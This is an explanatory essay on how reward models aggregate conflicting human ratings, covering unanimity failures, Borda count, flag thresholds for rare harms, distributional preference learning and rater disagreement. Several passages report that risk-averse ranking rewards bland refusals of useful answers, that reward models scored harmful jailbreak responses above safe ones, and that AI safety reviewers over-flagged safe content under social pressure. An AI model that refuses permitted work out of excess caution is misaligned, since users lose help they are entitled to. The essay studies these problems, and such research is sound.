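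*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) reduces the problem to one rater and three responses, each with two features. With numbers filled in, A has features (1, 0), B has (0, 0) and C has (−0.1, 0.1). The rater gives the first feature a weight of 0.5 and the second a weight of 1, so A is worth 0.5, C is worth 0.05 and B is worth 0. If a reward model's squared weights must add up to 1, the best fit has weights of about 0.998 and 0.055, which puts C at about −0.09, below B. The model therefore reverses the rater's preference for C over B, which is unanimous because there is only one rater.

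Because the weights are limited, putting more weight on one feature leaves less for the others. A differs greatly from B and C in the first feature, so putting nearly all the weight there makes the model confident about two of the three comparisons. B and C differ so little that getting their order wrong barely raises the loss. Training on many raters needs no explicit limit, because when raters disagree about some comparisons, large score gaps on those comparisons raise the loss whichever way they point. This restrains the weights in much the same way.

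Unanimity can also fail for more flexible reward models. Hollender and Kraiczy prove this for polynomials of any fixed degree and for networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width. But their proofs show only that unanimity fails on some dataset for each such model, not that it fails on ordinary datasets. The results also assume fixed features, whereas large reward models learn their features during training. And perfect agreement among many raters is rare.

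The result may matter more when the voters are a few written principles that a model uses to compare responses, as in Constitutional AI. A response that is both less helpful and more toxic than another could then receive the higher reward. Better data may help. Hollender and Kraiczy recover unanimity for linear models in an idealised setting where comparisons cover all directions of the feature space evenly and the two responses in every pair are the same distance apart. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) instead presents a training algorithm that produced fewer violations than a linear Bradley–Terry model on both synthetic and real preference data.

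This failure has a different cause from the one in the grant example. The votes record the unanimous preference, but the model loses it because one set of weights has to fit every comparison. Collecting data on how strongly people hold their preferences would not by itself prevent this loss.

### In defence of the Borda count

Many people would be content with red in the colour example, because everyone ranks it first or second, while two of the five rank blue last. Halpern and colleagues say the usual argument for Borda is that it tends to select a compromise that no group strongly opposes over the favourite of a narrow majority. This may be a reasonable goal for an assistant that gives the same kind of answer to millions of people. The standard objection is that Borda rewards bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike.

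Borda does not reliably find the compromise, though. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, with numbers added for illustration, two of three voters value option A at 1, option C at 0.9 and option B at 0. The third values B at 1, C at 0.5 and A at 0. C is everyone's second choice and has the highest total value, 2.3 against 2 for A, but A wins with 4 Borda points to C's 3. The first two voters value C almost as much as A, but each gives C a full point less because Borda uses only the order of the options.

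There are also conditions under which the complaint does not apply. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that preference learning ranks responses by their mean utility if people's deviations from the mean are independent across responses and follow the same distribution for each one, provided that small differences in mean utility affect the votes. Ordinary bell-shaped noise meets these conditions. The result holds because if A has a higher mean than B and both vary in the same way, A will beat any third response at least as often as B does. When raters differ only through random error of this kind, a developer can recover the order of the means from votes alone.

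The grant example violates the condition. If the assistant leaves the information out, every student's utility is 0, so nobody deviates from the mean. If it shows the information, 80% of students fall 2.2 units below the mean and 20% rise 8.8 units above it. Leaving the information out produces no similar spread to offset this one, so the many students with small losses outvote the few with large gains.

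## The case that an average hides rare and serious harm

The low-income students in the grant example are outvoted because they want something most students do not. Like the other raters, the pharmacist who scores a dangerous drug dose at 0 does not want to poison a child. The others outvote the pharmacist because they cannot see what is wrong, and they would presumably lower their scores if the pharmacist explained it.

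Advocates of a risk-averse approach argue that in such cases developers should focus more on low scores and the spread of scores than on the mean. They assume that one failure can do far more harm than many good answers do good, and that few sources can recognise the failure beforehand. If nine raters give a response an 8 and the pharmacist gives it a 0 because it recommends a fatal dose, its mean of 7.2 still ranks it above a response that all ten raters score at 7.

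### A dissenter who knows more

Fairness to minorities is a separate reason to listen to dissenters. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of hate-speech labels, argues that averaging presents a value-laden judgment as if it were a fact. That objection can be right even when no rater is mistaken, and a developer might answer it by giving different groups different responses. This would not help with the drug dose, which is dangerous whatever the user's values. The argument from risk would apply even if all the raters shared the same values.

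Raters differ in what they can recognise. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compared experts with crowdworkers who read the same conversations. In 48% of the conversations where the median expert judged a reply dismissive, at least one crowdworker saw it as validating or understanding. No two experts disagreed in that way about those conversations, which suggests that the crowdworkers lacked a skill and didn't just have different tastes. In most datasets, the cause of disagreement is harder to establish. The hate-speech study acknowledges that with three raters per post, a 2–1 split may reflect a real difference or one person's misreading.

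Pooling is much safer when everyone recognises the harm. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) builds on the Borda theorem to show that a reward model fitted to pooled preferences can keep a safety penalty that all raters share, even though their other preferences differ. Pooling is riskier when only a few raters would apply the penalty. *ECHO* (2025), a method for anticipating the harms of AI systems, normally keeps a type of harm only if at least half the annotators selected it. If none reaches half, it keeps the most popular choice. A harm that only one specialist in ten can recognise would rarely be kept under either rule.

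### Ten raters and one rare harm

Suppose ten raters check each response, and each rater has a one-in-ten chance of being someone who can recognise a certain harm. Those who can recognise it flag it 90% of the time. Everyone else flags at random 2% of the time, and on safe responses all raters do. The probability that a given rater flags a harmful response is therefore

0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.108

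against 0.02 for a safe one. If raters act independently, the chance of at least one flag on a harmful response is 1 − 0.892¹⁰, or 68%. The other entries follow from the same binomial arithmetic.

| Flags needed to stop a response | Harmful responses stopped | Safe responses stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | 18% |
| 2 | 30% | 1.6% |
| 3 | 8.5% | 0.09% |
| 6 (a majority) | 0.02% | almost none |

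A majority vote stops about one in 4,400 harmful responses. Condorcet's theorem does not justify a majority vote here, because each rater is far more likely to misjudge a harmful response than to recognize it.

The best threshold depends on how bad it is to miss a harmful response compared with blocking a safe one. Suppose 1% of 10,000 responses are harmful. Moving from two flags to one blocks about 39 more harmful responses and 1,650 more safe ones, which is worthwhile only if missing a harmful response is more than about 43 times as bad as blocking a safe one. Moving from three flags to two is worthwhile if it is more than about 7 times as bad. A developer might reasonably require one flag for advice on drug doses and three for jokes. A majority is the best threshold only if blocking a safe response is at least 29 times as bad as missing a harmful one, and few people would say that of a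 serious harm.

In this example, the average share of raters who flag a response is 10.8% for harmful responses and 2% for safe ones, but the developer loses that warning by asking only whether the share exceeds one half. With 100 raters of the same kind, a threshold of six flags would stop about 97% of harmful responses and 1.5% of safe ones, while a majority of 51 would still stop practically none.

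Using the mean as a reward creates a different problem that adding raters does not solve. Suppose raters give a response 0 if they flag it as harmful and 8 if they do not. Over many raters, the harmful response averages about 7.1 and the safe one about 7.8. If the harmful response is slightly better written, and raters who miss the harm give it a 9, its mean rises to 8.0 and it ranks above the safe one.

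If nobody on a panel can recognise the harm, no threshold will catch it, and 35% of these ten-person panels are like that. *JuryProbe* (2026) points out that disagreement on a panel of AI fact-checkers cannot reveal an error that every judge makes. Other alignment methods work similarly to a low threshold. Some developers use the lowest of several reward models' scores, and *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* proposes adding rules learned from under-represented groups to the majority's rules, where they can only raise the unsafe score.

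### Predicting a spread instead of a score

Developers often have only one label per comparison and no record of who gave it, so they cannot count flags. Siththaranjan and colleagues designed distributional preference learning for this situation. Their reward model gives each response a distribution of scores, which is meant to show how its score would vary with the hidden context. In the simpler version, the model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each response, and predicts

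P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below x. Training adjusts μ and σ until these probabilities fit the raters' choices. The spread is visible in comparisons because divisive responses win and lose less consistently. Suppose A's mean is 1 point above B's. If both standard deviations are 0.5, A should win 92% of the time. If A's standard deviation is 2, it should win only 69% of the time. A second, categorical version assigns a probability to each of ten evenly spaced scores, so it can represent a response that some raters love and others hate.

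Next, the researchers measure how much of the variation in scores the model's inputs explain:

r² = variance of the mean scores / (variance of the mean scores + average variance within a response)

A value near 1 means that the text of a response largely determines its score. When the value is low, much of the variance in scores comes from differences between contexts, so collecting more labels does not remove it.

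Finally, they rank responses by a low quantile of the distribution. The 1% quantile is the score that a response falls below only 1% of the time, and for a bell curve it lies 2.33 standard deviations below the mean. A response with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 has a 1% quantile of −1.33. A response with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.4 ranks higher, because its 1% quantile is −0.43. Choosing the quantile is similar to choosing the number of flags. If 10.8% of raters would give a response a 0, its 10% quantile is 0, but its 20% quantile doesn't reflect those ratings.

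### The jailbreak experiment

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on the Anthropic dataset that mixes helpfulness and harmlessness labels. A reward model could predict from the prompt which of the two the rater had judged, because most harmlessness prompts were attempts to provoke bad behaviour. To prevent this, they had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion. They then fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter language model Llama 2 into several reward models.

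The test used 187 pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. Each pair had one safe and one harmful response. The jailbreak rate is the share of these pairs in which the reward model scored the harmful response higher. Helpfulness accuracy is the share of pairs of responses to ordinary prompts in which the reward model gave the higher score to the response people judged more helpful.

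| Reward model | Training labels | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance, ranked by mean | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, ranked by 1% quantile | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, ranked by mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
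| Categorical, ranked by 1% quantile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Ranking by the low quantile roughly halved the standard model's jailbreak rate and lowered helpfulness accuracy by 2 points. The improvement came entirely from the quantile, since both new models did worse than the standard one when ranked by their means. The method also detected the mixture of criteria, because r² was lowest on the combined labels. For the mean-and-variance version, r² was 0.89 on helpfulness labels, 0.77 on harmlessness labels and 0.53 on both. For the categorical version, it was 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. A single r² is therefore hard to interpret by itself, because 0.53 came from mixed criteria in one version and a single criterion in the other.

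The experiment is small. The categorical model's gain amounts to about 22 of the 187 pairs, and the mean-and-variance model's to about 9. The researchers tested only how reward models ranked existing responses and did not train a chatbot. The harm was also less rare than in the ten-rater example, because about half the labels came from a person or model judging harmlessness. The results show that a low quantile can recover an objection that half the data support, but they do not show that it can recover one that only a single specialist among ten raters knows about.

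### What later work found

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested the mean-and-variance version on two datasets in which several people had labelled each pair of responses. The test measured how often the model rated a pair people disagreed on as more divisive than a pair they agreed on. Guessing would score 0.5, and the model scored 0.549 on one dataset and 0.573 on the other. It also predicted people's choices less accurately than a standard reward model, at 53% against 66% on one dataset and 57% against 68% on the other.

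Zhang and colleagues then trained a version that also used ties and the strength of each preference, and allowed for similar responses getting similar scores. It detected divisive pairs somewhat better, at 0.615 and 0.582, and matched the standard model's accuracy. The improvement therefore needed richer labels than plain choices. They also found that factors such as length, complexity or an unclear prompt influenced more than 75% of disagreements, so a rule that penalises all spread will often penalise responses for a divisive style rather than for being dangerous.

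A deeper difficulty with learning spread from comparisons is that the same choices can fit different sets of scores, and a low quantile can favour different responses depending on the set. In the grant example, the worst score is 0 without the information and −1 with it, so a low quantile favours leaving it out. If we subtract 10 from both of each low-income student's scores (0 without the information and +10 with it), every student still makes the same choice. But showing the information now scores −1 or 0, and leaving it out scores 0 or −10, so the low quantile favours showing it.

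*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) notes that such shifts never change anyone's choices. It also proves that, for normally distributed scores, pairwise comparisons are not enough to determine how people's scores for different responses vary together, but choices of the best of three are. Distributional preference learning avoids this problem by assuming that the scores of two responses vary independently. Even best-of-three choices do not determine the shift, so a developer who wants to rank responses by their worst cases has reason to collect ratings on a scale with a fixed meaning, where 0 might mean "could kill someone".

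Dorka (2024), in *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, used numerical ratings and trained policies. The reward model predicted 19 quantiles of each response's score. One policy maximised the mean of this distribution, and a second, risk-averse policy maximised the average of −e^(−λr), where r is the score and λ sets how heavily low scores count. With λ at 1, a guaranteed score of 1 gives −0.37 and an even chance of 0 or 2 gives −0.57, so this objective favours the guaranteed score. The risk-averse policy ended with higher scores in the lowest quarter of the distribution and a similar mean. But the same reward model scored responses in both training and testing. Dorka also left training on raters' raw, conflicting labels to future work, so the predicted spread may not match disagreement between people.

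Means can also hide rare harm among a single model's outputs. If 99% of a model's responses are worth 8 and 1% are worth −100, its mean is 6.92, which is higher than that of a model whose responses are always worth 6.5. In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced a limit on the trained model's average harm with a constraint that compares its whole distribution of harm with that of the starting model. They report that this produced less harmful responses than training with the average limit, with competitive helpfulness. The constraint cannot replace the pharmacist, because it protects against a model's rare failures only if the harm score captures them.

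### Bland refusals and careless vetoes

Critics object that ranking answers by their low scores rewards bland refusals. Few raters find a polite refusal dangerous, so its scores vary little and its worst score is tolerable, while almost any useful answer on medicine or law will worry someone. In an extreme example of this problem, the reward model trained only on harmlessness labels had the lowest jailbreak rate in the experiment but was no better than chance at recognising helpful answers.

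Defenders reply that the degree of caution can vary with the use. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained one model that takes the degree of caution as an input, α. Training aims to raise the average reward of the worst responses, and α is the fraction of responses that counts as the worst. A small α suits medical advice, while an α near 1 is close to ordinary training and suits creative writing, where they warn that too much caution makes a model less helpful. Their model performed nearly as well as models trained separately for each setting.

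Refusing can also be dangerous, as when someone asks how to recognise an overdose. A risk-averse rule handles such cases properly only if raters score refusals for the harm they cause instead of assuming they are safe. Standard tests may reward too much compliance. Among the 50 most divisive prompts that Zhang and colleagues found in one benchmark, 21 involved a choice between complying and refusing, and in all 21 the automated judge preferred the response that complied. A model trained to refuse whenever anyone thinks an answer unsafe would score badly on these prompts, even when its caution was justified.

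A single-flag rule also gives every rater a veto, including careless ones. If one of the ten raters flags half of all responses at random, the rule stops 58% of safe responses instead of 18%. Requiring two flags reduces this to 9%, but that doesn't work if raters share a tendency to over-flag. *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels* (2026) describes six AI reviewers that all received the same message wrongly labelling safe content as unsafe. The reviewers then flagged 87.5% of that content on average, and their majority vote flagged all of it.

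Careless raters may miss real harm more often than they report harm that isn't there. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied 100 people who rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100, and checked how consistently each person rated similar prompts. The less consistent half gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Part of the gap in ratings may be an artefact, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The researchers also did not test whether removing these raters produces a better reward model. But the result counts against the assumption that a lone flag usually comes from the least careful rater.

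Inconsistent raters can still raise false alarms. One person in the study gave 100 to a request for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and 0 to an equivalent request in different words. Developers can guard against this by checking a flag before acting on it. In the ten-rater example, suppose every response with at least one flag goes to a specialist, who stops 90% of harmful responses and 2% of safe ones, independently of the panel. Out of 10,000 responses, the specialist would review about 1,900, stop 61 of the 100 harmful ones and wrongly stop about 36 safe ones. The two-flag rule stops 30 harmful responses and 160 safe ones. However, the specialist must review nearly a fifth of all responses, and the developer must know which kind of specialist to ask.

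## Is disagreement among raters error or information?

Researchers who study labelling give opposite answers. In *The Consensus Trap* (2026), Munir, Mah and colleagues review 346 papers and argue that developers mistake real differences in how people see the world for noise, so averaging labels discards opinions. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many ratings express no settled preference, so much of what averaging discards was never an opinion. They say developers should check whether raters have preferences before debating how to combine them. Each view may be right about some ratings, in proportions that probably vary by task.

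### Four sources of disagreement

In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues separate three sources of disagreement: mistakes in doing the task, unclear instructions, and differences in values. Ghafouri and colleagues add unstable or absent preferences.

| Source | Example | What it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes in doing the task | A rater judges the user's message instead of the model's reply | Better training and quality checks |
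| Unclear instructions | A rule forbids offensive language but does not mention quotations | A clearer rule |
| Unstable or absent preferences | A rater gives the same greeting 10 points one day and 100 another | A better question, less weight on the answers, or leaving them out |
| Differences in values | Two raters understand a joke in the same way, and only one finds it acceptable | A decision about whose view should count, or different responses for different people |

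Averaging works well for random mistakes and changes of mind, because these cancel, but it works badly when the instructions are unclear. If half the raters apply a rule strictly and half loosely, their mean reflects a standard that none of them used.

The sources of disagreement also overlap. Oesterling and colleagues give the example of a rule that asks a model to encourage "a sense of brotherhood". A developer cannot clarify this rule without deciding whose idea of brotherhood to adopt, which means settling a dispute about values. And the minority is not always the side that made the mistake, as the pharmacist example showed.

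### Misread tasks and unclear rules

Most datasets contain only a few labels per item, too few to work out how any one rater thinks. In DICES-350, by contrast, 123 people each rated the safety of all 350 conversations, giving 43,050 labels. In each conversation, a user tried to provoke a chatbot into harmful replies. The raters were supposed to judge only the chatbot's reply. Safety experts also gave each conversation a reference label.

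Oesterling and colleagues used these labels to infer the rules each rater followed. A language model first noted which features each conversation contained, such as a false claim or a change of subject. For each rater, the researchers then fitted a list of feature combinations, any one of which was enough to mark a conversation unsafe. Comparing a rater's list with one fitted to the experts' labels showed where the two differed.

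They had checked the method on AI raters by telling one to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe, and the fitted rules recovered the difference. Across two other safety datasets, rules of this kind reproduced 71% to 83% of five AI models' labels. Such rules therefore summarise a rater's behaviour usefully but leave a sizeable part of it unexplained.

Some of the human raters had misunderstood the task and marked a conversation unsafe when the user said something harmful, even if the chatbot replied safely. Hiring more raters would not remove this error, because it always pushes the label towards "unsafe" and the new raters might misread the task in the same way.

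Other raters objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of challenging a harmful statement, or when it asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The experts had labelled such replies safe, but the instructions did not settle these cases. The objections are reasonable, since a friendly question can encourage the user to continue. Correcting these raters as if they had been careless would hide the gap in the instructions.

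The researchers also fitted rules to each demographic group's majority label. In one conversation, a user argued that the Earth is flat and surrounded by a wall of ice, and the chatbot replied warmly about the wonders of nature before changing the subject. Millennial raters tended to call this unsafe, while older raters tended to accept it. In another, the chatbot suggested tea for a cough. College-educated raters marked the reply unsafe, and raters with a high school education or less marked it safe.

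As the opening section described, a majority vote drops many such rules. The groups that lost least were mostly the largest in their categories, such as white raters and women, whose votes most influence the majority label. But groups can disagree for reasons other than values. College-educated raters may care more about the risks of medical advice, know more about coughs, or read the instructions more strictly. The rules describe what these raters objected to, but not which of these explanations is correct.

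Unclear wording can make raters disagree even when they think they are following the same instructions. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) cites a study in which paraphrasing the guidelines modestly lowered agreement between raters, from 0.81 to 0.72 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The raters had confirmed that the versions described the same task.

### Would the same rater answer the same way again?

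The simplest way to detect an unstable preference is to ask the same person twice. Suppose two people contradict each other on 30% of comparisons, while one person asked twice contradicts their own first answer on 10%. Instability alone would then produce a third of the disagreement between people, and stable differences between them would account for the other two thirds. In general,

stable share of disagreement = 1 − (rate of self-contradiction / rate of contradiction between people)

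Let p be the probability that a particular person prefers response A to response B. If asked twice, that person gives different answers with probability 2p(1 − p). Two people chosen at random disagree with probability 2m(1 − m), where m is the average of p over everyone. This probability exceeds the average probability of self-contradiction by twice the variance of p between people. If everybody has the same p, the variance is zero and all the disagreement comes from individuals answering inconsistently. The formula assumes that people do not remember their first answers. Remembering would make them look more consistent than they are.

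*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small test of whether raters repeat their own judgments. Participants compared pairs of chatbot responses to their own past questions. One response in each pair drew on stored facts about the participant. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 68% of cases. The figure was 74% when they had first called one response "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better". Some of the mismatches may be mild, because participants could also answer that the two responses were about the same.

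These ten people failed to repeat their own choice 32% of the time, while the contractors who labelled data for InstructGPT disagreed with one another only about 27% of the time. The tasks are too different to put these numbers into the formula, but the comparison shows that ordinary levels of disagreement do not prove that raters hold different views. To find out whether they do, a developer needs to measure, on the same task, how often raters disagree with each other and how often they fail to repeat their own choices.

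Ghafouri and colleagues looked for accidental repeats in PRISM, an existing dataset in which people score chatbot responses on a 100-point scale. They found 683 cases where the same person had rated two nearly identical exchanges, and the scores differed by 15 points or more in 20% of them. They then examined 44 inconsistent cases with identical exchanges and judged that in 25 of these the content gave no basis for a preference. One person, for example, scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100.

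In another 14 cases, they judged that the rater had formed a preference on the spot. One person gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether the rapper Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because neutrality seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other. Unlike the scores for "Hello", these ratings still contain some information about what the person cares about. The researchers chose all 44 cases because the scores conflicted, so the share without a real preference (25 of 44, or 57%) can't be generalized to all ratings.

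The PluriHarms dataset, the source of the harm ratings in the previous section, allows a second estimate of how repeatable ratings are. It contains three pairs of prompts that make the same request in different words. A person's two ratings were within 15 points of each other in 71% of cases and more than 30 points apart in 17%. Three pairs are a narrow basis for a general estimate, but both datasets suggest that most ratings are roughly repeatable and that a substantial minority are not.

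Recruiting raters carefully may not reduce inconsistency much. In PluriHarms, demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little or none of it, so a developer could not have used those traits to screen out inconsistent raters.

Consistency does not prove that a rating is informative, however. A rater who always judges the user's message instead of the chatbot's reply will give the same wrong answer every time. Ghafouri and colleagues make a similar point about a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" while others take it to mean "emotionally supportive". Repeat ratings can show that a rater's answers change, but not whether consistent disagreement comes from misreading the task or from different values.

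Forced choices can also create disagreement between people who would accept either response. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, asked 20 people in Malaysia to mark each of three responses to a prompt as acceptable or not, with three people judging each prompt. For 79% of the 107 prompts, two or more responses were each accepted by at least two of the three judges. Two answers can both be right when they rest on different readings of a question. For instance, Malaya became independent in 1957 and Malaysia was formed in 1963, so either year could answer a question about Malaysia's independence.

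Chua and colleagues conclude that selecting a single winner hides valid alternatives. But their participants accepted 65% of all responses, and if each response had independently had a 65% chance of being accepted by each participant, about 80% of prompts would have met the same test, close to the 79% that did. The result therefore shows that people often find several responses acceptable, but not that different communities favour different answers. Someone who has to choose between two acceptable responses may choose differently the next day, and a preference dataset would record the change as disagreement.

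### Disagreement about style

Zhang and colleagues studied why raters disagree in two datasets of ordinary requests to chatbots. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of responses with four raters each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five. Leaving aside pairs on which no rater had more than a slight preference, the raters disagreed about which response was better in 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2.

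The researchers then read samples of these disagreements and recorded the likely causes, allowing more than one for each pair.

| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length or level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Matters of taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Raters can disagree about a response because it contains an error that some of them miss or think unimportant. Such errors appear in a minority of the disagreements, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences rather than rater mistakes.

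That conclusion is plausible, but this method cannot establish it, because the researchers inferred the causes from the texts and did not ask the raters to choose again. A person who consistently likes short answers and a person who happened to like one that morning would leave the same record. The findings on repeated choices suggest that many raters are of the second kind, especially those with only slight preferences.

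Zhang and colleagues also tested whether reward models' predictions reflect disagreement among raters. They trained Bradley–Terry models on MultiPref and measured the probability each model gave to the response it favoured. A model trained on majority labels gave an average of 79% when no rater had opposed the majority's choice, and still gave 66% when most raters had called the pair a tie. A model trained on every individual label gave lower averages in the same two cases, 67% and 58%.

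On pairs that divided the raters, both kinds of model favoured one response about as strongly as on pairs where the raters agreed. Keeping all the labels therefore did not make the disagreement visible in the scores. Training a chatbot on those scores would push it towards one side's preferred style almost as strongly as if all the raters had preferred it. When raters disagree about length or formatting, the result is usually annoying but seldom dangerous.

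### How much depends on who the rater is

Differences between groups matter more when raters judge whether a text harms someone. *ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) contains about 40,000 ratings of 6,822 social media posts about eight groups, including Muslims, women and Black people. Each post had six raters, three from the group it discussed and three from outside it. All six judged whether the post would be toxic to that group.

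Insiders and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of posts. Outsiders sometimes missed harm that insiders recognised, but more often they saw harm where insiders saw none. Outsiders rated posts about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic than insiders did, and posts about Asian people as less toxic.

The 27.5% overstates the effect of group membership, because any two small panels will sometimes disagree. If insiders and outsiders did not differ at all, and on every post 75% of people would give one verdict and 25% the other, two panels of three would still reach different majority verdicts on about 26% of posts. The direction of the outsiders' errors is better evidence of a real group difference. They erred towards too much concern for some groups and too little for others, and the differences in ratings were statistically significant.

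This pattern complicates the advice to act on any single flag. A moderation system that followed this advice would catch harm that outsiders miss, but it could also remove posts that outsiders flag and the people it is meant to protect consider harmless.

*Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) presents DIVE, a dataset of 1,000 pairs of a prompt and an AI-generated image. Its 637 raters were spread evenly over 30 combinations of gender, age and ethnicity, and raters from between 20 and 30 of these combinations judged each image. The researchers chose images that an earlier panel had disagreed about, so DIVE shows how people disagree about hard cases but not how often they disagree in general.

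The groups differed only a little on average. When a woman and a man rated how harmful they personally found an image, the woman gave the higher score with probability 0.55, where 0.50 would mean no difference. The corresponding probability was 0.57 for Black and white raters and 0.503 for the youngest and oldest generations. The gaps were smaller still when raters estimated how harmful other people would find the image.

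By a rough calculation, such a gap explains little of the variation in individual ratings. If both groups' ratings follow bell curves of equal width, a probability of 0.57 implies that the group averages are a quarter of a standard deviation apart. In a pool with equal numbers from each group, a rater's group would then account for about 1.5% of the variance in ratings. For the gap between women and men, the figure is about 0.8%.

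Other studies find that demographic traits predict ratings only weakly. In *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, Pei and Jurgens (2023) analysed 13,036 ratings of offensiveness from 262 people. Women and men differed by 0.02 points, against a baseline rating of 2.0. Most other differences by gender, race and age were below a quarter of a point, although Hispanic or Latino raters gave scores about 0.4 points lower than the reference group. In *When the Majority is Wrong*, Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) built a model to predict individual ratings. Adding demographic information reduced its average error by 10%, and adding both demographic information and survey answers reduced it by 22%.

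The extra gain from the survey answers suggests that some of the variation within demographic groups is predictable and therefore not random. People of the same age and ethnicity can have different experiences and opinions, so developers who recruit a few people from each group and treat each of them as its representative risk missing those differences. In DIVE, young Black raters agreed with one another 39% more than with everyone else, but for most groups the difference was small.

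A group's average score may differ little from everyone else's because it rates some images higher and others lower. Rastogi and colleagues therefore simulated safety checks by drawing panels of five raters, some from a single group and some from everyone outside it. They counted an image only if one panel flagged it and the other passed it, with the same panel flagging it in at least half of 100 draws. Among the 450 images that the dataset listed as possible cases of bias, panels of South Asian, Latino or Black raters each flagged between 24 and 28 (about 6%) that panels from outside the group passed. A mixed panel that averages its scores would usually miss these images.

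Raters trained in safety policy also had trouble with images involving bias. They missed far more of the harm that the diverse raters saw in these images than in sexually explicit or violent ones. Rastogi and colleagues did not know the policy raters' backgrounds, so the gap could come from the raters' training, their life experience or the policy itself.

### Training on the same ratings in different ways

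If disagreement contains useful information, a model should behave differently when its training data preserve it. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate chatbot responses to prompts about gender. About three people rated each of the 1,761 responses, and they gave different scores to about 85% of them. An extended version of the paper (2025) reports that the researchers had removed about a quarter of their recruits for failing attention checks, finishing too fast or answering carelessly, so obvious carelessness probably doesn't explain most of the disagreement.

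The researchers made five training sets from the five-point toxicity ratings, using a different way of handling disagreement for each. They fine-tuned seven language models on each set by direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on preferences without a separate reward model. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, then scored how toxic the fine-tuned models' outputs were.

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
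|---|---|
| Every individual rating | −0.242 |
| Mean rating, rounded to the nearest point | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| First rater only | −0.146 |
| Only responses on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than a majority vote did. Ali and colleagues take this as evidence that disagreement carries a safety signal. But the mean did almost as well, so averaging kept most of the benefit. A majority vote did little better than a single rater. One possible reason is that a single severe rating can raise the mean without changing the majority vote. If three people rate a response's toxicity at 1, 1 and 5, the majority vote is 1 and the rounded mean is 2.

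The amount of training data may explain part of these results. There were 5,475 individual toxicity ratings but only 1,761 responses, and raters agreed fully on roughly 260 of those responses, so the consensus set was probably far smaller than the others. With three raters and five possible scores, many responses would also have had no majority. A fair test would give every method the same number of training examples. A lower toxicity score also does not show that the model now respects the views of the people who disagreed, because it measures only toxicity.

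In the same experiments, models trained on women's ratings were less toxic than models trained on men's by 0.035. The difference between using the mean and using a majority vote was about twice as large, at 0.071. In this setting, how the developer combined the ratings affected toxicity more than whether the raters were women or men.

Suvarna and colleagues ran a similar comparison with a model that classifies posts as toxic or not. They fine-tuned it separately on three sets of labels and tested each version against insiders' labels on 669 posts. Accuracy rose from 64.3% before fine-tuning to 75.2% with insiders' labels, 72.3% with outsiders' labels and 74.9% with a majority vote of both. The version trained on insiders' labels classified about 19 more posts correctly than the one trained on outsiders' labels, but only about two more than the one trained on the majority vote, a difference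 too small to mean anything. The test assumes that insiders are right about what harms them, which is reasonable but is also a judgment about whose view should count.

Conflicting preferences can harm the minority more when they are used to train a chatbot than when they are used to train these classifiers, which make one judgement about each post. *No Preference Left Behind* (2024) tracked a model during direct preference optimisation on data with majority and minority preferences. As training went on, the model increasingly favoured the majority's choices. Where the minority's choices differed, it started out preferring the responses they had rejected, and that preference grew stronger. This would happen whether the minority labels were sincere or mistaken, so the result shows how training affects minority preferences but not whether those preferences contained useful information.

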